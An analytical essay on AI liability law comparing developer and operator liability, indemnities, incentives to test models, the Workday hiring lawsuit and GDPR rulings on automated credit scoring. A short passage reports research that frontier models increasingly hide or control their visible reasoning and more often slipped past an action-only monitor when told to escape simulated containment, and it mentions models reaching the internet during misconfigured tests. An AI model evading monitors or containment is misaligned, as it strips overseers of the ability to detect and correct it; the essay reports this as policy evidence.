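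AI developers have tightly limited their liability since at least the early years of commercial chatbots. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023), part of the Future of Life Institute's campaign for strict developer liability, collected clauses from five companies. OpenAI limited its liability to the greater of twelve months' payments or $100. Anthropic's limit was six months' payments or $100, and Google limited its liability for its programming interfaces to six months' payments. Inflection AI capped direct damages at $100. Some of these terms were for consumers, so they are not perfectly comparable to today's business contracts. Anthropic has since doubled its period to twelve months, but that makes little difference to a lender that owes millions.

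In the EU, contract terms cannot defeat an injured person's claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, but they can still determine which company bears the loss. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void the indemnities that frontier developers demand for catastrophes, but it would not require those developers to give indemnities themselves.

### Why copyright claims are different

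Microsoft and Google announced copyright indemnities for business customers in 2023. Anthropic's took effect on 1 January 2024, according to the company announcement reproduced in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. Developers can evidently take on their customers' liability when they want the business enough.

Indemnities from the developer are unusually well suited to copyright claims. The developer chose the training data, which the customer has never seen, and it can filter outputs that copy protected work. It also has an interest in how courts rule on training data. Under Anthropic's terms, the company that provides an indemnity controls the defence, including the choice of lawyers, so a developer can keep a customer with a weak case from setting a bad precedent.

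A wrongful refusal depends much more on what the developer's customer does. The same scoring model might cause few losses at a lender whose clerks check every refusal and many losses at a lender whose clerks check none. A developer charging both lenders the same price would have to cover the careless lender's mistakes. The indemnity would also weaken each lender's reason to supervise the model, just as developer liability does.

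Conditions on the indemnity could reduce this problem. OpenAI withholds its copyright indemnity from customers who disabled or ignored its safety features, or who knew that an output was likely to infringe. A developer could similarly limit its indemnity for wrongful refusals to cases where a clerk had reviewed the file. It would then need some way to check that the review was genuine.

Strict operator liability might lead customers to demand indemnities of this kind. Many currently have little reason to, because they rarely expect a rejected borrower to sue and win. The absence of these indemnities from today's contracts therefore does not prove that developers would refuse them. But a developer with few serious rivals could keep its current terms, and one that agreed to an indemnity would probably raise its price to cover the expected cost. The indemnity would still reward safety work,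 because each accident the developer prevented would save it money.

### What a buyer can observe

Customers can already compare some kinds of reliability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

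Suppose a business asks 1,000 questions and each model is unable to answer 200 of them. The business would get 118 false answers from the model with the highest of these guessing rates and 8 from the model with the lowest. If each false answer led to 50 euros in damages, a liable business should be willing to pay up to 5,500 euros more for the model with the lowest rate. Real models also differ in how many questions they can answer, so the guessing rate alone doesn't show which model is the better purchase. Still, operator liability could allow the developer of a model that guesses less to charge a higher price.

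A lender has more trouble measuring the error that cost the borrower 3,000 euros. It learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. To find out, it would have to lend to some applicants the model had rejected. Without such a trial, a model that wrongly refuses many people can look cautious and accurate.

Rare failures are also hard to detect. Suppose a model makes a mistake costing $1 million once in every 100,000 uses. A customer that tests it 10,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake, even though the expected harm from 10,000 real uses is $100,000. The developer can pool the experience of all its customers, but it has little reason to publish results that would lower the price it can charge.

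Even good tests can go out of date when the model changes. OpenAI's services agreement allows it to update its services and requires it to notify the customer if an update materially reduces their functionality. A change in how a model treats unusual employment records might not count as reduced functionality, and a lender that did not repeat its tests could miss the change.

Alignment failures can be harder still to observe, because a model's answers may look fine while its reasoning does not. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated containment, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. A lender is unlikely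 to judge these risks better than AISI, and it will not pay extra for a reduction in risk that it cannot detect.

Operator liability is likely to increase spending on factual accuracy and other qualities that customers can test. It gives much less support to interpretability research, or to training that prevents rare and well-hidden misbehaviour. A developer with a limited safety budget might even move money away from that work to improve the qualities customers can test. Independent audits could help if they measured the less visible risks, but only as far as auditors had reliable methods.

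### Suing the vendor instead

Sometimes the injured person can sue the developer instead of the operator. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

American employment discrimination law covers an employer's "agent" as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that Workday was such an agent. She reasoned that, on his account, employers had delegated part of their hiring to software that recommended some candidates and rejected others. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, meaning a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally.

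Chang argues that Workday can be an employer's agent even though the employer cannot inspect the rules inside Workday's software. An agent normally acts under its principal's control, but Chang says the law requires only a right of control, which the employer keeps because it can switch off features, override results or end the contract. Chang also thinks the theory can survive the federal government's withdrawal of its guidance on AI in hiring, because it rests on the statute's wording and ordinary agency law.

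In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. Mobley had to meet only a low standard for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

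On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger classes of applicants and asked Lin to dissolve the group bringing age-discrimination claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says that applicants described the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not turned on a disputed feature as from 112 that had. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

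Workday's argument about evidence would matter under strict operator liability too. An applicant who hears nothing back cannot tell whether software rejected her, and she would still have to prove that it did. Group claims make it worthwhile to investigate. If the court breaks up the group, few applicants will be able to afford an investigation on their own.

If Mobley wins, vendors of hiring software will have a direct reason to test it for discrimination, even if their customers won't pay for the testing. They may also try to look less like decision-makers, for example by giving recruiters a ranking and leaving every rejection to them. Some recruiters would then catch mistakes, but others would reject everyone near the bottom of the list.

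The theory would be harder to use against a company that supplied only the general-purpose model behind a hiring product. Chang distinguishes vendors that take a substantial part in hiring decisions from those that merely provide a tool, such as a database with no scoring system. A model developer could argue that it too merely provides a tool, and could cite contract terms that make the customer responsible for judging every output.

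## Whether liability makes developers study their models or avoid knowing

Because safety tests can give victims evidence, liability might lead a developer to test less. Supporters of strict liability expect developers to test anyway, because a company that must pay for harm whether or not it knew of the danger cannot avoid liability by staying ignorant. Critics answer that victims must still prove what injured them, and that the best proof often comes from the company's own research.

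### When finding a flaw saves money

The economic argument for strict liability goes back to Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). In its model, a company does not know whether its activity is safe or dangerous, but it can pay to find out before choosing its precautions. Strict liability leads the company to gather as much information as is best for society, according to the summary of this result in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014).

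Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden flaw that would cause $400 million of harm. Retraining the model would halve the harm but cost $30 million, so it makes sense only if the developer knows the flaw is there. Without a test, the developer releases the model as it is, and the expected harm is $20 million. With a reliable test, it retrains only when it finds the flaw, and the expected cost of retraining and remaining harm is $11.5 million. The test is therefore worth $8.5 million, both to society and to a developer that pays for all the harm.

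The results for negligence are more mixed. In another 1992 paper, Kaplow and Shavell argued that companies may spend too much on information under a negligence rule, because a company can avoid liability by learning what care the law requires and taking it. Shavell found that the outcome depends on whether courts judge only a company's precautions or also its decision to investigate. If a court considered only whether a developer had responded sensibly to the dangers it knew about, ignorance would be a good defence.

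Insurance can weaken the incentive to investigate under either rule. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider risk-averse companies and insurers that base premiums on what each company knows. In the example, a developer that hadn't tested its model could insure against the harm for a fixed $20 million. If it tested, it would have a 95 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 5 per cent chance of paying $230 million for retraining and a much more expensive policy. Testing is cheaper on average, but a small developer might still prefer the fixed premium.

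### Evidence that only the manufacturer can produce

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that Shavell wrongly assumes victims can get their evidence elsewhere. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce research showing that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, and sometimes nobody else knows what the product contains. Yet more than 80 per cent of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research available. The American government could not supply the missing research. By 1987 it had run animal cancer tests on only 308 of the 594 substances that its agencies had nominated, and each study took six to eight years.

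A manufacturer that does no research can usually avoid liability for delayed harm, while one that investigates may produce the evidence claimants would otherwise lack. Wagner describes this as "immunity for ignorance" combined with a "penalty for knowledge". Some American courts excuse a manufacturer whose testing was state of the art, but claimants can often sue where courts reject that defence, and testing that falls slightly short of that standard gives no protection. Strict liability does not solve the problem, because victims must still prove causation.

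Suppose victims of the flawed model could prove causation only 20 per cent of the time without the developer's test results, but 90 per cent with them. A developer that did not test would expect to pay $4 million. One that tested would have a 5 per cent chance of spending $30 million on retraining and paying $180 million in damages, an expected cost of $10.5 million. The test would still save society $8.5 million, but it would leave the developer $6.5 million worse off even if the test were free. Testing would benefit the developer only if victims could prove causation more than about half the time without the results.

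Wagner blames the courts only in part for the shortage of research, since markets and regulators also did little to reward testing. Her argument also applies imperfectly to AI, because it concerns injuries that appear years later and could have many causes. A chatbot that gives someone dangerous advice may leave a transcript, and outsiders can question a model in hours, while testing a chemical on animals takes years. The refused borrower is more like the cancer patient, because she can see her low score but not the error behind it.

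Interpretability research fits Wagner's argument even better. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) describes how companies, especially in the biomedical field, have postponed or reduced liability by controlling research on their products. An AI developer whose model weights are secret could do something similar, because outsiders cannot examine the model's inner computations without its permission, and it could give access only to testers it expected to be friendly. Ramakrishnan points out that independent testers depend on developers for access, and that many of them used to work for the companies they now assess and may still own shares in them.

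### Logs, published weights and punitive damages

Ramakrishnan also doubts that strict liability would make developers indifferent to what their records contain. Proof that a developer knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, and can persuade a jury to award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of damages, but he thinks compensation for other losses would often be too small to make companies careful.

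Evidence about causation can cost a strictly liable developer more than one liable only for negligence. Suppose a record would raise the chance that victims can prove causation in a $100 million claim from 20 to 60 per cent. The record would add $40 million to a strictly liable developer's expected damages. If victims also had to prove carelessness, and had an even chance of doing so, it would add $20 million. Evidence of carelessness matters more under negligence, where it can decide whether victims receive anything. Ramakrishnan accepts that each rule is worse in one respect, and that any duty to compensate will discourage some investigation.

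His main example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights or keep them on its own servers and sell access through a programming interface. The interface can log who used the model and for what. If a criminal uses published weights for a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model was involved. The developer can therefore reduce its liability by choosing the riskier form of release.

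Suppose a model would cause $100 million of expected harm if its developer hosted it and $300 million if the developer published its weights. Victims could trace 80 per cent of the harm to the model if it were hosted, but only 10 per cent if it were published. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $80 million for hosting and $30 million for publishing, so it would save $50 million by choosing the release that does $200 million more harm. Under negligence, a court might well find hosting careful and publishing careless. The developer would then owe nothing for hosting and $30 million for publishing, so it would host the model unless publishing brought in at least $30 million more.

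This is a weakness of strict developer liability, and it affects alignment investment directly, because a developer also needs logs to notice misuse and stop it. Negligence corrects it only partly. Victims who cannot identify the model lose under either rule, unless a court relaxes the proof of causation for a clearly careless defendant. If the court found hosting careless too, the developer would again face $80 million for hosting and $30 million for publishing. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would not solve the problem either, since a victim would still have to show that the published model or a version of it had contributed to the catastrophe.

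### What lawsuits bring to light

*An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Jacob and Shapira, 2022) defends negligence because negligence lawsuits produce information about companies. A claimant who must prove carelessness has to find out which precautions a company took and what it decided internally. A claimant under strict liability has less reason to ask how the company behaved. Customers can learn from a negligence case and buy elsewhere. Negligence can therefore reduce the amount of a risky activity by reducing demand for it, an effect that economists had usually credited to strict liability.

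Ramakrishnan thinks the difference may be modest for AI, because claimants can win larger awards by proving serious wrongdoing even when they do not need to prove fault. He also objects to making an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. The early lawsuits give him some support. Several complaints against OpenAI over suicides and killings, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In its defense, OpenAI has cited its tests before and after release, including a published safety scorecard.

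Test records can therefore help a developer as well as hurt it, at least where the court is judging whether the developer took reasonable care. The complaints are only allegations, and they do not show whether OpenAI has since tested more or recorded less. Settlements, such as those by Character.AI and Google, may also keep evidence from the public.

Developers publish some unflattering findings, such as Anthropic's account of its models reaching the internet during tests that a third party had misconfigured. But Anthropic risked less by describing those incidents than it would by publishing evidence that it had ignored a known flaw.

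### A developer that leaves the damages to its customers

The effect of strict operator liability on a developer's research has to be inferred, because these arguments mostly concern companies that are liable themselves. A developer that is not liable has less to fear from its own records, because a victim suing the lender does not need to know what the developer knew. The records could still hurt the developer if the victim sued it for negligence or the lender sought to recover what it had paid.

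Under operator liability, the developer also gains less from what its research shows. In the example of the flawed model, if victims could always prove causation, testing and retraining would reduce the operators' expected damages from $20 million to $10 million, at an average retraining cost of $1.5 million to the developer. If the developer could collect 40 per cent of the operators' saving through higher prices, the test would be worth $2.5 million to it, compared with $8.5 million if it were strictly liable. The test would be worth nothing to the developer if customers could not see the improvement.

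A developer's incentive to study its models also depends on whether it must share the results. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) study companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When buyers bear the harm, a company that is allowed to keep its results secret will publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers become suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding bad results or never tested.

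Suppose a model is equally likely to be harmless or risky. Its developer earns $100 million if customers know it is harmless, $36 million if they know it is risky, and $64 million if they know that nobody has tested it. If the law requires disclosure, a developer that tests earns $68 million on average, only $4 million more than one that does not. Suppose instead that disclosure is voluntary and that a silent developer earns $49 million because customers suspect it is hiding a bad result. A developer that tests then has an even chance of earning $100 million or $49 million, an average of $74.5 million, so the test is worth $25.5 million. The developer would run a $10 million test only if it could hide a bad result.

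Mandatory disclosure gives buyers better information about the products that companies have tested, but leads companies to test fewer of them. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. In their basic model, the choice makes no difference when producers are strictly liable, because buyers expect full compensation and so do not care about the danger.

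An operator that must pay for a model's accidents is in much the same position as the uncompensated buyer. This suggests that strict operator liability would bring back the trade-off between testing and disclosure that strict developer liability avoids. A legislature that held operators strictly liable and required developers to publish all their test results might get less testing than it expected.

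Polinsky and Shavell add that a strictly liable company may want to publish even bad news about its product if buyers can take precautions. A liable developer would gain by telling a lender that its model misreads gaps in employment records, because clerks could then check those files. If only the lender were liable, the developer would have to weigh the warning against lost sales. The lender could require this information by contract, especially where data-protection law obliges lenders to explain their decisions.

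Operator liability would remove the perverse incentive to publish weights, because the developer would owe nothing whether or not victims could trace the model. But it would also give the developer no incentive to keep the safer, logged version.

### Making ignorance expensive

The legislature could change how much a developer gains from testing while keeping the same party liable. The table lists costs for the earlier example of a strictly liable developer whose model may have a $400 million flaw. These costs include retraining and damages but not the price of the test.

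| Rule on evidence | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims can always prove causation | $20 million | $11.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Test results raise victims' chance of proof from 20 to 90 per cent | $4 million | $10.5 million | −$6.5 million |
| Victims may not use test results, so their chance stays at 20 per cent | $4 million | $3.5 million | $0.5 million |
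| The court presumes causation if the developer did not test; otherwise victims have a 90 per cent chance | $20 million | $10.5 million | $9.5 million |

Protected disclosure corresponds to the third row. It would let developers report test results to a regulator without claimants being able to use them in court. This removes the penalty for testing but offers almost no reward, and leaves most victims without compensation. A presumption against developers that did not test works much better in this example, but it would need a clear definition of adequate testing, or developers might escape it with a token test.

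The revised Product Liability Directive already includes a presumption against manufacturers that disobey a disclosure order, but an order to compile documents is probably not an order to run new experiments. For chemicals, *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin 2010) proposes treating the failure to test as a public nuisance, so that a court could order testing before anyone had proved an injury.

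Requiring documentation is a milder remedy. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point to aviation, where software makers must keep records throughout development for authorities to audit. They argue that such records reduce the legal exposure of responsible AI developers. This is plausible under negligence, where a record of care is a defence, but much less so under strict liability. They also warn that developers can keep records and still overlook uncomfortable knowledge, a practice that researchers studying Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima called "strategic overlooking".

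Regulators can also require specific tests, but they have to know what to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Similarly, an AI developer required to run standard tests for known dangers could comply without looking for new ones. Independent auditors with access to the model might look further, if their contracts let them choose what to examine.

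Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. While testing Mythos 5's hacking ability, AISI discovered how it behaved towards real people. But a bare duty to report incidents gives a developer a reason not to look for them. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer found liable for an injury should pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed independent investigators. For catastrophes, he would consider making directors personally liable if the company had not employed such investigators. These penalties would apply only after a victim had won a case against the developer, so under a rule that directs victims' claims to the operator, a regulator would have to impose them instead.

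## What data-protection enforcement did to automated decisions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what companies may do with personal data. Its main duties fall on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. In the loan example, the controller is the lender. A developer that only licenses a scoring model to the lender is normally not a controller. A developer that runs the model for the lender is usually a processor, which follows the lender's instructions and has fewer duties.

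The GDPR therefore offers a partial test of operator liability. If duties on operators lead their suppliers to build better models, years of enforcement should have produced some evidence of this.

### How the GDPR differs from strict liability

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. All three exceptions require safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

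Article 15 entitles people to see the data a company holds about them. If the company made an automated decision, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 82 entitles a person to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. Unlike the revised Product Liability Directive, it covers purely financial losses, so the refused borrower could claim her 3,000 euros. If several companies are liable for the same unlawful processing, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can recover the others' shares. A company avoids liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In the *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this liability is based on fault, which is presumed until the company disproves it.

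Regulators can also fine companies up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, decided the same month, the CJEU held that they may fine a company only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A company meets this test if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if its managers knew nothing about the conduct.

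The larger difference from strict liability is that the borrower must show a breach of the GDPR. Suppose the lender had a legal basis for automating the decision, used correct data, explained the refusal and gave her a genuine review, but the model still underestimated her creditworthiness. She would probably get nothing, whereas a strictly liable lender would owe her 3,000 euros. Strict liability would therefore give lenders a reason to make fewer wrongful refusals, while the GDPR mainly encourages them to follow a lawful procedure.

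### When a credit score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells scores that predict how likely people are to pay their debts. The dispute in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

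She complained to the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU applied the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the third condition, the effect on the borrower, the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

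The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling closed this gap by placing the duty on the credit agency that supplies the score, rather than just on the lender (Boardman, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*).

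This is good evidence that a legal duty can apply to a supplier, but weaker evidence for operator liability. SCHUFA was responsible as a controller in its own right, since it collected the data and calculated the scores, not because banks passed their costs on to it. The ruling would not directly apply to a developer that licensed its model to the lender and never handled an applicant's data.

### Proving that the score mattered

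Within days of the ruling, Hoffmann (2023) observed in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that nobody knew when a score would stop being decisive or how a company could prove that a score was not decisive.

German courts disagreed on claims against SCHUFA, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. In 2025 a court in Bamberg awarded a claimant 1,000 euros and prohibited SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score solely by automated means. A court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive and awarded 3,000 euros for several violations. SCHUFA said it would appeal. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich dismissed similar claims because the claimants had not shown that the score determined a particular decision. At the time, all of these claimants had sued SCHUFA rather than a bank.

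On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier to prove that a credit score led to a refusal. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, by the lawyer Hubrig (2026), explains that if SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company refuses a contract shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason. A refused borrower no longer needs the bank's internal documents to prove this.

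The same rulings limited the right to an explanation. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, the claimants had already received their stored data, their recent scores and the types of data behind them, but wanted to know how the scoring method worked. The court partly overturned four judgments in their favour and sent the cases back. Under the rulings, a person can demand a fuller explanation only once a score has had real consequences for her. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to control one's data into a way of limiting damage afterwards. Someone whose score rests on a mistake may learn of it only after losing a flat or a loan.

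The woman who had complained in 2018 waited about seven years for a result. In late 2025 the Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA had not adequately explained her score of 85.96 per cent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA had to describe what it had actually done with her data, not just provide general information. The authority had to act against SCHUFA but could choose how, according to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce. A company that expects to spend seven years in court has only a weak reason to change its model early.

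### SCHUFA's simpler score

SCHUFA eventually changed its model, introducing a new score on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The old system used more than 250 criteria to produce six scores for different industries (Blasek, 2025). The new one uses twelve criteria, and a person can check her score, which runs from 100 to 999, by adding up the points for each.

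Consumers and companies now see the same SCHUFA score. Previously, consumers received a "basic score" that differed from the ones SCHUFA sold to businesses, according to BIIA. A person could therefore have checked her own score without learning what the bank had seen.

It is less certain that the CJEU caused the change. SCHUFA attributes the new score to changes in consumer behaviour since 2016 and public demand for transparency, and does not mention the ruling. It also says that its transparency campaign began in 2022, as Blasek notes, a year before the judgment. But the Wiesbaden court had referred the case to the CJEU in October 2021, so SCHUFA already knew it might lose. The ruling and the threat of new legislation probably contributed, though SCHUFA might have simplified the score anyway.

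BIIA reported that SCHUFA postponed the launch of its new score from late 2025 until enough business customers had adapted their processes to it. A supplier that redesigns its model may have to wait for operators to rebuild the systems around it, which would slow the response to any liability rule.

SCHUFA's new credit score is clearer than the old one, but not necessarily more accurate. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), examines complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026. Some people's ratings had fallen although their finances had not changed. One man with more than 300,000 euros in cash and no debts objected to a score of 695. Others lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank, and several said SCHUFA had answered their questions with general remarks. The federation chose striking cases,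 so its report cannot show how common these problems are or whether the new score predicts repayment worse than the old one.

Simplifying a model can reduce wrongful refusals even if it makes the model less accurate. Suppose a complex model wrongly refuses 300 of 10,000 applicants, and none of the 300 can tell what went wrong. A simpler model wrongly refuses 350, but a fifth of them spot a mistake in the explanation and get the loan, which leaves 280 wrongly refused. If only a tenth succeeded, 315 would remain and the complex model would be better. A duty to explain leads companies to choose the simpler model in both cases, while a lender that paid for every wrongful refusal would want to find out which case it was in.

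Germany has also given credit scoring a new legal basis. Parliament passed section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act on 17 April 2026, with detailed rules on which data a score may use and what people must be told, according to the Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026). The section took effect on 20 November. It was intended to bring scoring within Article 22's exception for decisions that a law authorises. If the section complies with EU law, credit agencies that follow its rules can keep producing decisive scores automatically.

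### What a company has to explain

The loss was smaller in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone operator refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that the company had not explained the result properly, but it provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment.

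A second court appointed an expert, who thought the woman needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company could not avoid explaining a decision by pointing out that its system was complicated.

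Trade secrets don't defeat the right to an explanation either. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not settle the matter in advance.

The judgment gives developers some reason to make their models explainable, because a lender cannot describe a procedure that its supplier will not disclose. The lender could demand documentation and testing tools in its contract and choose a supplier that provides them. This is the most plausible way for the GDPR to affect a developer that is not a controller.

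However, the explanation that the judges suggested may require little research. The lender could run the refused borrower's application again with a shorter gap in her employment record. If she would have passed with a gap of four months instead of nine, the lender could tell her so without doing interpretability research to find out why the model penalises gaps. She might then challenge the decision by pointing out that she had been on parental leave.

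More advanced models could make it harder to meet the requirement to explain the procedure "actually" applied. A language model can write a fluent reason for refusing a loan even if that reason played no part in the result, and giving the borrower that text would not explain how the lender reached its decision. If regulators required evidence that explanations were faithful, the GDPR would give developers a much stronger reason to study their models' internal workings.

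### What regulators punished

The Italian data-protection authority imposed early fines on Deliveroo and Glovo's subsidiary Foodinho, delivery companies that used algorithms to manage their riders' work. In 2025 Hamburg's authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company over automated refusals of credit cards, according to its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025).

| Date | Company | Fine | Conduct | Remedy |
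|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Foodinho | 2.6 million euros | Did not properly inform riders about automated management or let them contest its decisions | Correct the violations and check the system for errors and discrimination |
| July 2021 | Deliveroo Italy | 2.5 million euros | Did not explain clearly how its system assigned work | Correct the violations and check the system for errors and discrimination |
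| November 2024 | Foodinho | 5 million euros | Included automated scoring and assignment of riders without the required safeguards | Change how it managed riders and stop using their biometric data |
| September 2025 | Unnamed financial company in Hamburg | 492,000 euros | Did not adequately explain automated refusals to customers with good credit | Company improved its procedure during the case |

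The Italian orders came closest to requiring alignment investment, since the companies had to check their systems for errors and discriminatory effects. But the corporate groups that ran these delivery services also controlled the software, so the cases do not show whether pressure on an operator affects an independent developer. Foodinho's second fine suggests that the first had not been enough to make it treat riders lawfully.

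In Hamburg, a company's automated system refused card applications from several people with good credit. The city's data-protection authority, the HmbBfDI, fined the company because it did not give them adequate reasons when they asked. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve how it handled such requests. The company accepted the fine. The authority did not report any change to the model that had refused the applicants.

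Hamburg's fine of 492,000 euros is small compared with what strict liability might cost. At 3,000 euros each, it would compensate 164 wrongly refused borrowers. The lender in the earlier example, which wrongly refused 2,000 people, would owe about twelve times as much. It could avoid a fine like Hamburg's by writing better letters, but it could reduce its damages only by wrongly refusing fewer people or by lending to those it had wrongly refused after a review.

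### Adding a human reviewer

Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to put an employee between the model and the customer. The law is meant to encourage supervision by an employee who reads the file and can overturn the result. An employee who approves every refusal without reading the file changes nothing for the applicant.

European regulators' guidelines on automated decisions, which the CJEU cited in the Dun & Bradstreet case, don't allow organisations to escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA judgment also makes a nominal reviewer less useful to the supplier of a score, because a bank whose clerks follow a low score in almost every case draws strongly on it, even if a clerk signs the refusal.

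Lenders still have reason to keep evidence of review. PayTechLaw advises lenders that don't want the score to play a determining role to show that they assessed the whole application, possibly with "documented human involvement". This is sensible advice, and following it may lead a lender to consider applications more carefully. But a lender can also document a nominal review, which costs much less.

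Suppose a model refuses 2,000 loan applicants, 300 of them wrongly, and a clerk paid 40 euros an hour reviews every refusal. If she spends fifteen minutes on each file, the reviews cost 20,000 euros. Suppose she reverses 100 of the wrong refusals, sparing those applicants 300,000 euros in total losses. If she spends only thirty seconds on each file and confirms every refusal, the reviews cost about 670 euros and help no one. A strictly liable lender would pay for the longer reviews because they would cut its damages by 300,000 euros. A lender concerned only with Article 22 would choose the shorter ones and save more than 19,000 euros, unless a regulator was likely to notice.

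Research outside lending suggests that reviewers can change outcomes, though not always for the better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information about the families that did not depend on the score, an advantage that a clerk who sees only the score lacks.

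*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) reports a less encouraging result from companies that had adopted a test for job applicants. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Those managers were evidently exercising real judgment, but it made their decisions worse on this measure. Neither study tested reviewers added to comply with Article 22. Together they suggest that a regulator should look at which decisions reviewers change and whether the changes were right, since a high rate of overrides can be as bad a sign as a low one.

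### Giving up automation

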